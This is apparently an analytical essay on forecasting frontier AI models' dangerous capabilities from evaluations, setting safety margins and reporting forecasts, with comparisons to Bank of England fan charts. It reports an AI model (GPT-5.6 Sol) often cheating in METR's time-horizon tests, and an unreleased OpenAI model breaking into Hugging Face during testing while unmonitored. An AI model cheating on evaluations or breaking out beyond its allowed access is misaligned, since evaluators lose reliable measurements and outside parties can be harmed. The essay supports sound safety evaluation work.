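Sometimes a model fails every attempt at every milestone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much reassurance this gives about an attacker who keeps trying. It uses a published test in which two Gemini models each failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. If a model's success rate is the same at all four milestones, that rate could still be as high as 8.8%, at 97.5% confidence.

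The risk then depends on how much progress the attacker loses after a failure. If every failure means starting again, the attacker needs four successes in a row, and the chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 185 attempts, counting each try at a single milestone as one attempt. If the attacker keeps their progress, any four successes are enough. The chance is then about 0.8% after 10 attempts and 1.2% after 11, so it stays below 1% for only 10 attempts. An intruder who keeps control of each computer they break into is closer to this second case. Both limits assume that the attacker has no other route and does not improve with practice.

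### Forecasts for models that do not exist yet

Evaluators can also use results from existing models to forecast how later models will score. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made separate forecasts for weak and strong elicitation. They first fitted a straight line to the leading models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts a rating into a benchmark score.

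For the low-elicitation forecasts on SWE-Bench Verified and Cybench, they ran 17 models in one simple scaffold, with at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens per attempt. For the high-elicitation forecasts, they added the best publicly reported scores. The difference could be large. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-Bench Verified in their scaffold and 62% in the best public one. They also made a low-elicitation forecast for RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which a score of 1 matches human experts. In early 2025, they published these forecasts for January 2026:

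| Benchmark | Low elicitation | High elicitation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 81% at the end of 2025 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 89% for a model from November 2025 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | Slower progress than some forecasters expected |

The 81% comes from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which also reports a median survey forecast of 88%. The high-elicitation forecast was therefore slightly too high, and about as accurate as the survey. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* also reports slower progress than the group had predicted, with a best score of 74.5% by mid-2025 instead of 85%. Pimpale and colleagues expected a model to reach 90% around March 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April. These results don't test the low-elicitation forecast, because the models were not limited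 to the simple scaffold it assumed.

The Cybench forecast was much too low. Pimpale and colleagues expected strong elicitation to reach 90% around December 2026, with a 95% interval starting in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, succeeded on 89% of attempts in Anthropic's tests, which used 35 of the benchmark's challenges. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 100% in February 2026. Anthropic reports 100% for single attempts, although the website AI World describes the result as success within 30 attempts, which would make the comparison unfair.

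A likely reason for the error is that few people had tried to improve Cybench scores before 2025. Pimpale and colleagues suggested this to explain why their two Cybench forecasts were only 11 points apart, compared with 33 on SWE-Bench Verified. The "high-elicitation" forecast for Cybench was therefore largely based on weak elicitation. They also warned that their forecasts did not account for models that use more computing to reason. Survey respondents underestimated progress on Cybench too. Epoch AI suggests that some failed to extend the existing trend, while others overestimated developers' reluctance to publish high scores on a hacking test.

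The RE-Bench forecast is harder to judge. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that two of the project's staff had expected faster progress than occurred, but that doesn't show whether 0.73 was too high. The forecast for when models would match the human experts had a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to be much use.

A related method predicts a model's missing scores from its other scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23% of the possible pairs. Two numbers per model explained most of the differences between models. With a model's scores on five benchmarks, they could predict its other scores with a median error of 3.9 percentage points. In a test on 27 models that used only data from before each model's release, plus five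 of its own scores, the median error was 4.8 points.

An evaluator could use this method to look for weak elicitation, since a launch score far below the prediction would be a reason to check the scaffold. But the public scores come from many setups, so the method predicts what someone would probably report, not the best the model can do. If everyone has used weak scaffolds on a benchmark, the prediction will also be too low.

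### What a new scaffold changes

A forecast based on repeated attempts applies only to the setup that produced them. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) defines a task's success probability for one fixed combination of model, scaffold, environment and grader. If someone changes the scaffold, the earlier attempts no longer show how often the model will succeed.

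The search scaffold that failed on the *Blow Out* question is an extreme case. An evaluator could conclude from its 128 failures, with 95% confidence, that it had less than a 2.3% chance of finding the right page on each attempt. That would have been correct for the original scaffold, but the revised one nearly always found the page. Ten thousand more attempts with the original would have made the estimate more precise without showing how easy the problem was to fix.

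Pimpale and colleagues' high-elicitation forecasts allow for better scaffolds, but only as much as people had already improved them on the same benchmark. A record of how estimates for past models were revised gives a broader estimate of what new scaffolds might add. An evaluator who has already extended a model's results to 1,000 attempts should leave out the part of those revisions that came from extra attempts.

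## Reporting an evaluation as a forecast

Evaluators who have estimated how far a launch score is likely to rise must still decide what to publish. The Bank of England reported its estimates of past economic growth in a fan chart, which shows a range of possible values and how likely each part of the range is.

### The Bank of England's fan chart

From November 2007, the Bank of England's quarterly chart of economic growth covered the past as well as the future, with a dashed vertical line marking the start of the forecast period. To the right of the line, coloured bands showed how the economy might grow. To the left, they showed how the statistics office might revise its figures for past growth, and a solid line showed its latest figures. According to the Bank's *Inflation Report fan charts November 2017* (2017), growth should fall in the darkest central band 30 times in 100, in each of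 the two surrounding pairs of bands 30 times, and outside the fan the other 10 times.

In February 2018, the official estimate was that the UK economy had grown by 1.5% over the year to the end of 2017. *Real-Time Perceptions of Historical GDP Data Uncertainty* (Galvão and Mitchell, 2023) reports that the Bank of England attached a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points to this figure. If the Bank expected no revision on average, it thought there was a 95% chance that the revised figure would lie between −0.7% and 3.7%. Readers given only the 1.5% could not have worked out that this implied about a 9% chance that the economy had shrunk.

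The solid line also ran below the centre of the fan, because the Bank expected the office to raise its figures. It expected upward revisions to every first estimate from 2007 to early 2018. For recent quarters, the typical error in the Bank's central estimates was usually 3–8% smaller than in the official figures, although the difference was rarely statistically significant.

The Bank published the numbers behind its charts, along with the probability that inflation would exceed its target in each coming quarter. It also listed its assumptions, such as the path of interest rates, and drew a second growth chart that assumed rates would stay at 0.5%.

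The Bank of England's earliest inflation charts, from 1993 to 1996, were much simpler than its later ones. *The Inflation Report projections* explains that staff shaded a band around the central forecast, extending above and below it by the average forecast error of the previous ten years. An AI evaluator with only a few past models could start the same way.

### What a forecast report should contain

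An evaluator can give readers similar information about an AI model in a short written report with eight items.

| Item | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Measured score and setup | Someone else can repeat the test |
| Quantity forecast | Nobody can check a forecast of "capability", but they can check a time horizon on a named set of tasks |
| User and budget | A government can afford runs that a lone attacker can't |
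| Date | Without a date, a forecast that a model will cross a threshold can never turn out wrong |
| Probability distribution | It shows how far the result could be from the median |
| Chance of crossing each threshold | Decisions about safeguards depend on it |
| Method and assumptions | Readers can change an assumption and redo the calculation |
| Dates of retests | Someone has to measure the outcome |

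Evaluators need to describe the setup in more detail than they might expect. Two days after Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it corrected the document to say that Fable 5 had done best on one benchmark at "high effort", not "max effort". Anyone who had repeated the test from the original description would have used the wrong setting.

The measured part of the report should include a capability curve where possible. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at large budgets show what well-funded attackers could do, while results at small budgets show how easily people with few resources could misuse the model.

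Evaluators should report measured results separately from forecasts, and Singh and Singh propose a standard for doing this with repeated attempts. An evaluator who runs 16 attempts at each task would report the direct estimate of pass@16, the range of pass@1000 values consistent with the results, and, under a separate heading, a single forecast of pass@1000 with the name of the statistical model behind it. Readers who saw all three in one table without labels would probably trust the forecast as much as the measurement.

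### A sample report

The following report uses the invented model with a 2-hour time horizon and the forecast already calculated for it. The setup, user and retest dates are also invented.

> On 1 December 2026, the evaluators measured a time horizon of 2 hours (50% success) for Model X on version 3 of their tasks, using their standard scaffold, 10 million tokens per attempt and five attempts per task. They forecast that on 1 December 2027 they will measure a horizon of 4.6 hours on the same tasks (median, with an 80% interval of 1.9 to 11.1 hours) for a skilled user with any public scaffold and $100 per attempt. They estimate a 21% chance that this horizon will exceed the 8-hour threshold. That chance would be 4% if the launch setup was strong and 40% if it was weak. The forecast adds the average revision of 12 earlier models to the launch score, which assumes that people will improve this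 model about as much. The evaluators will retest the model in June and December 2027, work on elicitation for at least 200 hours each time, and publish every result.

A shorter report might say only that Model X is below the 8-hour threshold. That would also be true of a model with a measured horizon of 7 hours, which by the same method would have about an 85% chance of exceeding 8 hours a year later. The shorter report also can't turn out to be wrong, because it contains no forecast.

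### What developers and evaluators publish now

Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, compare each model with the company's thresholds. In July 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research and was not close to replacing the company's research staff. In its later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. Readers can't tell from these labels whether the estimated probability doubled or rose tenfold. Neither judgement is a forecast of what the same model or its successors will be able to do later.

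When OpenAI released the programming model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it expected later models to cross its "High" cybersecurity threshold "in the near future". By July 2026, it was treating all three models in a new family as High in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The forecast came true within eight months, but it had no date or probability, so it might have seemed just as correct if the crossing had taken two years. OpenAI also decides which of its models to treat as High, so it was judging its own forecast.

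The evidence on Google DeepMind's reporting is older. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that Google had reported dangerous capability results for Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards in place. Google noted that the model refused more often than earlier ones but did not publish refusal rates. Users could remove the safeguards by fine-tuning the model, so these scores were a poor basis for forecasting what an attacker could do. The paper's review mentions no forecast for Gemini 1.5 or its successors.

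Bowen and colleagues found even less detail in Meta's public account of its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests on Llama 3.1. It was a single sentence, in which the company said it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" in what malicious actors could do. They want companies at least to state whether a model crossed specific thresholds, which would be an improvement but still not a forecast.

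The UK's AISI publishes results by token budget. In April 2026, it tested Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones with up to 100 million tokens and forecast that the model would do better still with more. This can be checked by running the same version with more tokens, but AISI did not say how much better it expected the model to do. The shaded band around each model's curve in AISI's chart shows the best and worst attempts AISI had already made, so it is not a forecast of later ones.

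AISI also estimates how quickly successive models are improving. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI put the doubling time for cyber capabilities at eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months by February 2026. Over six months, the first figure implies growth of about 70% and the second about 140%. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

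METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contains most of the items in the table, but its forecast is about later models. METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then estimated the longest time horizon that OpenAI's models were likely to reach over the next six months if existing trends continued.

METR drew bootstrap samples from its results, each giving an estimate of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon and of how quickly the horizons of OpenAI's models had been growing. It projected each estimate forward from a date before the model's release, because OpenAI might have had an equally capable model internally by then. The 97.5th percentile for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR thought that most reasonable versions of this calculation would put the upper bound below 20 hours. It considered a horizon of even 20 hours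 too short for a model to speed up AI research tenfold or to survive without human help, the two dangers it was studying.

METR also published checks on its assumptions. Removing seven tasks that seemed faulty raised the measured horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. The model had up to 32 million tokens per attempt but gained little beyond 5 million, and OpenAI's own scaffold appeared to do worse than METR's. OpenAI said it had shared any elicitation technique known to improve performance drastically. However, METR gave an upper bound instead of a full distribution, so readers can't calculate from it the chance that a later model would exceed 8 hours.

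It is difficult to tell whether the bound held. It covers models that OpenAI may never have released, and METR did not get a reliable score for the next OpenAI model on its list of evaluation reports. That model, GPT-5.6 Sol, often cheated when METR (2026) tested it in June 2026. Its estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting cheating as success had raised the estimate only to 3 hours 50 minutes. A forecast report should therefore state how the evaluators will treat cheating when they measure the outcome.

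### How to score a forecast

The simplest measure for a threshold forecast is the Brier score:

Brier score = (q − o)²

where q is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the model crosses the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the December 2027 retest of Model X finds a horizon of 6 hours. The model has not crossed the 8-hour threshold, so the forecast of 21% scores 0.21², or 0.044. An evaluator who had said there was no chance of crossing would have scored a perfect 0.

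One result can't show which forecast was better, because the confident evaluator may have been lucky. If the true probability of crossing is p, the expected score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is lowest when q equals p. An evaluator therefore can't expect to improve the score by reporting a probability other than the one they believe. If two out of ten similar models crossed the threshold, forecasts of 21% would average 0.16, and forecasts of 0% would average 0.20.

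The Brier score uses only one point in the distribution. To judge the whole distribution, evaluators can use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ [F(y) − 1(x ≤ y)]² dy

where F(y) is the forecast probability that the result will be y or less, x is the actual result, and 1(x ≤ y) equals 1 if x is no greater than y and 0 otherwise. This adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is simply the distance between that number and the result.

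The table shows the scores for Model X if the retest finds 6 hours, measured in doublings.

| Forecast | CRPS |
|---|---|
| 2 hours (the launch score) | 1.58 |
| 4.6 hours (the median alone) | 0.38 |
| Full distribution with a median of 4.6 hours | 0.29 |

Most of the improvement comes from correcting for expected revisions. The full distribution does a little better than its median alone because it gave some probability to results near 6 hours. If the retest had found exactly 4.6 hours, the median alone would have scored 0 and the distribution 0.23.

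Evaluators can also check interval coverage, the share of results that fall within the forecast intervals. The 6-hour result is inside the 80% interval, as about 80% of results should be over many forecasts. Detecting a problem takes many forecasts, because even if the intervals are correct, six or fewer of ten independent results will fall inside them about 12% of the time. Elder and Kapetanios, in *Assessing the MPC's fan charts*, found that six years of growth and inflation data had mostly matched the Bank's bands, but they considered the sample too small for strong conclusions. Coverage also doesn't penalise intervals for being too wide. An interval from one minute to a thousand hours would be useless, but it would nearly always contain the result.

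Galvão and Mitchell used both measures to judge the Bank's estimates of past growth, taking the figure published three years after the first estimate as the outcome. The Bank's 68% intervals for first estimates contained the outcome 68% of the time. Its 68% intervals for figures about three years old contained the outcome 97% of the time, so the Bank was overstating the remaining uncertainty.

They also scored a simple alternative forecast based on the average and spread of past revisions, similar to the method in the sample report. The alternative's CRPS was 6% worse than the Bank's for first estimates but 40% better for three-year-old figures. A mechanical forecast can therefore be about as good as expert judgement, although this one used revisions going back to 1983.

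The result also depends on which later figure counts as the outcome. The Bank's intervals for older figures looked better when Galvão and Mitchell used estimates published after four years instead of three. *The GDP fan charts* (2008) found that how well the Bank's longer-term forecasts performed depended partly on which growth figures were used. For an AI model, the report should name the retest that will count, so that nobody can choose a more favourable one afterwards.

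A forecast can also be good on average but wrong about extremes. Lloyd, Mantoan and Manuel (2023), in *When Growth-at-Risk Hits the Fan*, found that statistical models designed for the task estimated the risk of very low growth better than the Bank's fan charts did. Dangerous capability thresholds often lie near the upper end of a forecast, so evaluators should score threshold probabilities separately.

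### When nobody has tried to cross the threshold

If nobody retests Model X, its best known horizon will still be 2 hours in December 2027. The evaluators could then count the threshold as not crossed, but this would show only that nobody had published a higher score. Attackers who had found a better method would probably keep it secret.

A failed test may not show that a model lacks a capability. In AISI's first tests, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. The model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

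The forecast should therefore apply only if the evaluators put in a stated amount of work, such as the 200 hours in the sample report. If they do less, they should leave the forecast unscored. This condition won't show what an attacker could do with a year of work, but it gives the forecast a measurable outcome.

Evaluators should also score only the retests they planned at launch. Suppose that 4 out of 20 models would cross a threshold with enough effort. If every crossing becomes public but evaluators retest only half of the other 16 models, the recorded rate will be 4 in 12, or 33%, instead of 20%. If only half the crossings become public and evaluators count untested models as not crossing, the recorded rate will be 2 in 20, or 10%. Retesting a random sample chosen at launch avoids both errors. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists two broader risk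 assessments in 2026, one starting in February and the other in August. Evaluators could retest older models as part of regular assessments like these.

### Does a forecast give false precision?

Twelve past models are not enough to distinguish a 21% chance from 15% or 30%. An evaluator can make this clear by writing "about one in five" and showing how the estimate changes under other assumptions, as the sample report does. If the evaluator published only the launch score, readers would have to guess how uncertain it was. Galvão and Mitchell surveyed 104 experts who had seen an official growth estimate with no margin of error, and the experts disagreed widely about how uncertain the estimate was.

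More seriously, a carefully calculated distribution may leave out the event that matters most. The Bank of England did not predict the jump in inflation after the pandemic. Its governor, Andrew Bailey, later said he expected the Bank to drop fan charts as part of a set of reforms, according to Today in the Markets' *BoE prepares for 'once in a generation' overhaul in forecasting*. A growing number of officials preferred to describe alternative scenarios, possibly alongside a central forecast.

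AI evaluators could publish scenarios as well as a distribution. For Model X, they might add that a new scaffold that doubled its time horizon three times would raise it to 16 hours, without claiming to know how likely that is. Sometimes they should not publish a distribution. When METR left out GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts, the 95% interval for its time horizon ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR said that none of its estimates was a robust measurement, and it relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge the risk.

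### Could developers choose convenient assumptions?

A developer could make a model seem safer by describing its launch setup as strong, which would lower the forecast chance that Model X crosses the threshold from 21% to 4%. It could also assume a less skilled user, a smaller budget or an earlier date. Scoring forecasts for accuracy would not always expose this, because a forecast for users who spend $10 per attempt might be accurate but irrelevant to an attacker who spends $10,000.

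Someone other than the developer should therefore choose the user, budget, date and threshold before the tests begin. Britain has a similar arrangement for public finances, in which the independent Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) must judge whether the government has a better than 50% chance of meeting its own fiscal targets. The OBR's *Do you take a deliberately cautious view in your forecasts?* explains that the OBR tries to make its forecasts equally likely to be too high or too low, and bases its fan charts on errors in past official forecasts. An independent AI evaluator could likewise estimate the chance that a model will stay below a developer's threshold.

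Developers could also be required to publish a standard forecast next to their own, one that adjusts the evaluation result only by the average revision to past models' results. If the standard method gave 21% and the developer's method gave 4%, readers would know that the 17-point difference came from the developer's assumptions. The developer might have good reasons for those assumptions, but it would have to explain them.

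An independent evaluator would still need information from the developer. METR did not verify OpenAI's statements about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's reports on both that model and GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said the approval requirement had not changed its conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol, but warned the public not to treat that evaluation as robust formal oversight. Some details may be too sensitive to publish, and Bowen and colleagues suggest that companies share those with government bodies instead. Attackers would learn little from the assumed budget, the forecast date or the probability of crossing a threshold, so developers have less reason to keep these secret.

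## Using the forecast at a safety threshold

A developer has to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards before anyone knows how far its score will rise. Developers usually handle this by adding a fixed safety margin. A forecast lets the developer base the size of that margin on evidence and weigh the downsides of acting too early or too late.

### Fixed margins

METR's example evaluation protocol adds a margin because the developer may improve a model before the next round of tests, and outsiders may improve it too, particularly if they steal the weights. Davidson and colleagues also recommend a buffer for the expected gains from techniques applied after training. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets alert thresholds low enough to warn that a model might reach a dangerous level before its next tests.

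The tests in Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, were meant to show that a model would stay below the dangerous level even with six times the effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. By Davidson and colleagues' estimates, a single good technique could use up most of that sixfold margin.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and that some tests lacked basic elicitation such as chain-of-thought prompting. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic dropped the figure because evaluators could not yet predict confidently how large the buffer should be. The May 2025 version of the policy allowed Anthropic to release a model with its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently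 far away" from a threshold.

### What the frameworks require now

Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026, requires a risk report every three to six months covering all of Anthropic's publicly released models. The company must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks. A better scaffold for an old model doesn't trigger a separate analysis, so its effects may not be disclosed until the next regular report. The policy commits Anthropic to "significant effort" in investigating risks but sets no minimum for elicitation.

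Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research already depends on a forecast. Anthropic treats it as crossed if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automated research. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had crossed this threshold, based on the models it expected to build. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that a day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both judgements can be right, since the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the company's rate of progress. But the policy sets no minimum probability for what Anthropic "expects", so outsiders can't tell how strong the evidence had to be.

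The announcement may have come late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed the early warning threshold, although it agreed that they posed little catastrophic risk.

Crossing a threshold also commits Anthropic to less than it once did. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the company originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The current policy recommends the strictest measures to the whole industry, but Anthropic doesn't promise to follow them alone. The policy does require an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report on models past the research threshold.

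OpenAI's framework of April 2025 calls any single round of elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the tests are meant to find an upper bound. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement would apply during training, so it would not by itself make OpenAI retest released models.

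In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. The code requires a safety margin that allows for capability gained after the assessment, weak elicitation, and how accurate similar assessments have been. Evaluators can hardly account for past accuracy without a record of past revisions. The code also calls for elicitation that matches what likely misusers could manage. Developers generally have to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. METR (2025) publishes a template for company frameworks, with sections on when the developer expects to reach higher risk tiers and on monitoring after release.

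Companies have done little to justify their margins. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 company frameworks against 65 criteria. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and without that definition nobody can tell whether a margin is large enough. The scores cover written commitments, which may differ from practice, and they predate Anthropic's new policy and OpenAI's rewrite.

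### Setting the margin from a forecast

Suppose a time horizon of 8 hours would be dangerous, as in the earlier example of Model X, which had a horizon of 2 hours at launch. A fixed margin of two doublings would trigger protection at 2 hours. A model scoring just below that would not trigger protection, even though its chance of exceeding 8 hours within a year would be about 4% if its launch setup had been strong and 40% if the setup had been weak.

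A developer could instead choose an acceptable risk and work backwards to a launch score. The table shows the launch score at which the chance of exceeding 8 hours within a year reaches 10%, based on the forecasts from the 12 invented past models.

| Basis for the forecast | Launch score that triggers protection | Margin in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Strong launch setup | 2.6 hours | 1.6 |
| All 12 past models | 1.4 hours | 2.5 |
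| Weak launch setup | 1.1 hours | 2.8 |

A developer therefore has a reason to elicit its models thoroughly at launch, because it then needs a smaller margin. The margin also depends on how much risk the developer accepts. Accepting only a 1% chance would lower the trigger based on all 12 models from 1.4 hours to about 36 minutes.

Fixed margins are easy for outsiders to check, and a developer can't shrink them by calling its setup strong. A developer could keep a fixed minimum margin and use the forecast only to enlarge it. Where there is no record of past revisions, a low fixed threshold may be the only option. A template by METR takes this approach with public benchmarks. A model counts as below the threshold only if it scores less than a conservative figure on every benchmark. The developer also promises to try several scaffolds and check the records of attempts for simple failures.

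### Choosing the cutoff from the costs

The 10% figure can come from a comparison of two costs. Let L be the cost of leaving a dangerous model unprotected, C the cost of a needless precaution, and p the forecast probability that the model will become dangerous. Then

expected cost of waiting = p · L

expected cost of acting = (1 − p) · C

Acting is cheaper when

p > C / (C + L)

If L is nine times C, the cutoff is 10%. Model X has a 21% chance of exceeding the 8-hour threshold within a year, so the expected loss is 0.21 × 9C, or about 1.9C, from waiting and 0.79C from acting. The developer should protect the model, even though its launch score of 2 hours and its median forecast of 4.6 hours are both below the threshold.

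The decision would be the same if the true chance were 15% or 30%, so the forecast doesn't have to be precise. But the decision would change if the launch setup was strong and the chance was only 4%. Suppose half of all such models had strong setups and half had weak ones. Protecting them all would cost 0.78C per model on average, and protecting only those with weak setups would cost 0.48C, so finding out which setups were strong would be worth up to 0.3C per model.

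Estimating L is much harder than estimating p. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Suppose such an event would cost $200 billion and an unprotected dangerous model had a 1% chance of causing it. L would be $2 billion, and if a needless precaution cost $100 million, the cutoff would be about 5%. If the chance were only 0.1%, the cutoff would be 33%, and the forecast for Model X would no longer justify the precaution. Nobody knows these probabilities well, but if developers published the ones they used, others could challenge them.

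The rule also assumes that the safeguards work. With L at nine times C, a precaution that costs C prevents harm worth 10C when the model is dangerous. If it prevented only half of that harm, the cutoff would rise to 20%.

### Should the published estimate be deliberately high?

An evaluator who fears underestimating a model might publish a higher figure. Suppose they add 0.8 doublings to every forecast, which raises Model X's median from 4.6 to 8 hours. For a model with the same launch score and a strong setup, the padding would raise the stated chance of crossing the threshold from 4% to about 22%. A developer with a 10% cutoff would then protect that model, at an expected loss of 0.96C, when waiting would have had an expected loss of 0.36C. A developer that knew about the padding might subtract its own guess at the amount, and readers would no longer know what the evaluator or the developer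 believed the chance to be.

Developers also have to use a single forecast for several decisions. A developer should add cheap monitoring at a lower probability than it would need to cancel a release, so no single amount of padding suits both decisions. Padding also worsens the forecasts' scores, which makes it harder to see whether the evaluators are improving. It is better to publish an unbiased estimate and build caution into the cutoff for each decision.

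However, an evaluator has reasons to prefer a high estimate. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that gives an upper bound on how dangerous a model could be in use. A dozen past models also provide little evidence about rare, very large gains, so a distribution fitted to them may understate the danger. If the developer chooses the cutoff, an evaluator who thinks the cutoff is reckless can add caution only by raising the estimate.

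Publishing a clearly labelled upper percentile would meet most of these concerns. The 90th percentile of the forecast for Model X is 11.1 hours. Requiring protection whenever the 90th percentile exceeds the threshold is the same as acting on a 10% chance of crossing it, but readers can see how much caution was added. They can also check the figure later, since about one result in ten should exceed it. An evaluator who suspects that large gains are more common than the record suggests should widen the distribution and explain why. To prevent reckless cutoffs, someone other than the developer should set them.

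### Hosted models and published weights

Users reach a hosted model through the developer's servers, so the developer can retest it as methods improve and then restrict or withdraw it. If the developer publishes the weights, people can keep copies that nobody can recall. Redwood Research argues that a developer probably can't assemble a test team that can substitute for the entire research community. A developer that hosts its model doesn't need such a team as long as the model stays secure on its servers, because it can rerun its tests with each new method.

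The forecast for a hosted model therefore must cover only the time until the next retest plus the time needed to install safeguards. A forecast for published weights must cover the whole period in which people might use them to cause harm. The table applies the earlier assumption that launch scores start 1.7 doublings too low and that a tenth of the remaining shortfall disappears every month. It uses the same margin of error throughout.

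| Time since launch | Expected gain for Model X (doublings) | Chance of exceeding 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.6 | 8% |
| 5 months | 0.7 | 10% |
| 12 months | 1.2 | 21% |
| 24 months | 1.6 | 33% |

If the developer planned no retest for a year, it should protect the model at launch. If it hosted the model and could install safeguards within a month, it could wait, as long as it finished a retest by the fourth month. To publish the weights, it would have to accept at least the 33% chance, far above the cutoff. The real difference is probably larger, because models have less time to diverge in four months than in two years.

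Waiting is still risky when a model is hosted. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* suggests that people would probably notice small-scale misuse of a hosted model before large-scale misuse, in time for the developer to withdraw it. But a skilled attacker might succeed before anyone noticed. A thief who copied the weights could also keep using them after the withdrawal, so a developer with weak security should forecast over the longer period.

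A developer could also host a model for a year before deciding whether to publish its weights. If the longest horizon anyone had reached by then was 3 hours, the expected further gain would be about 0.5 doublings, which would bring the horizon to 4.2 hours. Hosted use would provide little evidence of what people could do by fine-tuning the weights freely, so the evaluators would have to test that themselves.

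### When to retest early

Some events should trigger a retest before the scheduled date:

- a new scaffold or prompt greatly raises a similar model's score
- the price of the model's tokens falls sharply
- the developer gives users new tools or lets them fine-tune the model
- someone misuses the model seriously or steals its weights

The developer can make the first two more precise in the launch report. For example, it might promise a retest if any public scaffold more than doubles a similar model's time horizon, or if the token price halves. Stelling and colleagues note that better scaffolding can make new safeguards necessary even when the model has not changed.

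A fixed schedule can be too demanding. Anthropic found that testing every three months led its staff to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough ones and better methods. It once finished three days late because staff were improving their elicitation, and it then extended the interval to six months. A rushed retest may miss the gains evaluators are looking for, so it makes sense to run a few quick tests often and save the full evaluation for when those tests or an outside event suggest a change.

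Computing cost is a weaker reason to test less. If a needless precaution costs $100 million, it would be worth up to $30 million to learn whether Model X's launch setup was strong. AISI paid an average of $10 per attempt for its long cyber tests, and at that price $30 million would buy three million attempts. Skilled staff and access to the model are more likely to be scarce.

### False alarms and missed dangers

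With a cutoff of 10%, most precautions will turn out to be unnecessary. If 100 models each had a 21% chance of crossing the threshold, a developer would take precautions with all of them, and about 79 would never cross it. This is expected, because the cutoff treats a missed danger as nine times worse than a false alarm, but precautions still take computing power and delay training. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed. OpenAI also paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold.

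Some of the harm from delaying a release falls on users. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up. If those models would have helped doctors or programmers, C should include the lost benefit. Leaving it out would make the cutoff too low. A narrower precaution, such as restricting only a model's hacking abilities, can reduce C and so justify acting at a lower probability.

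OpenAI also recently missed a danger when one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, during testing. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities.

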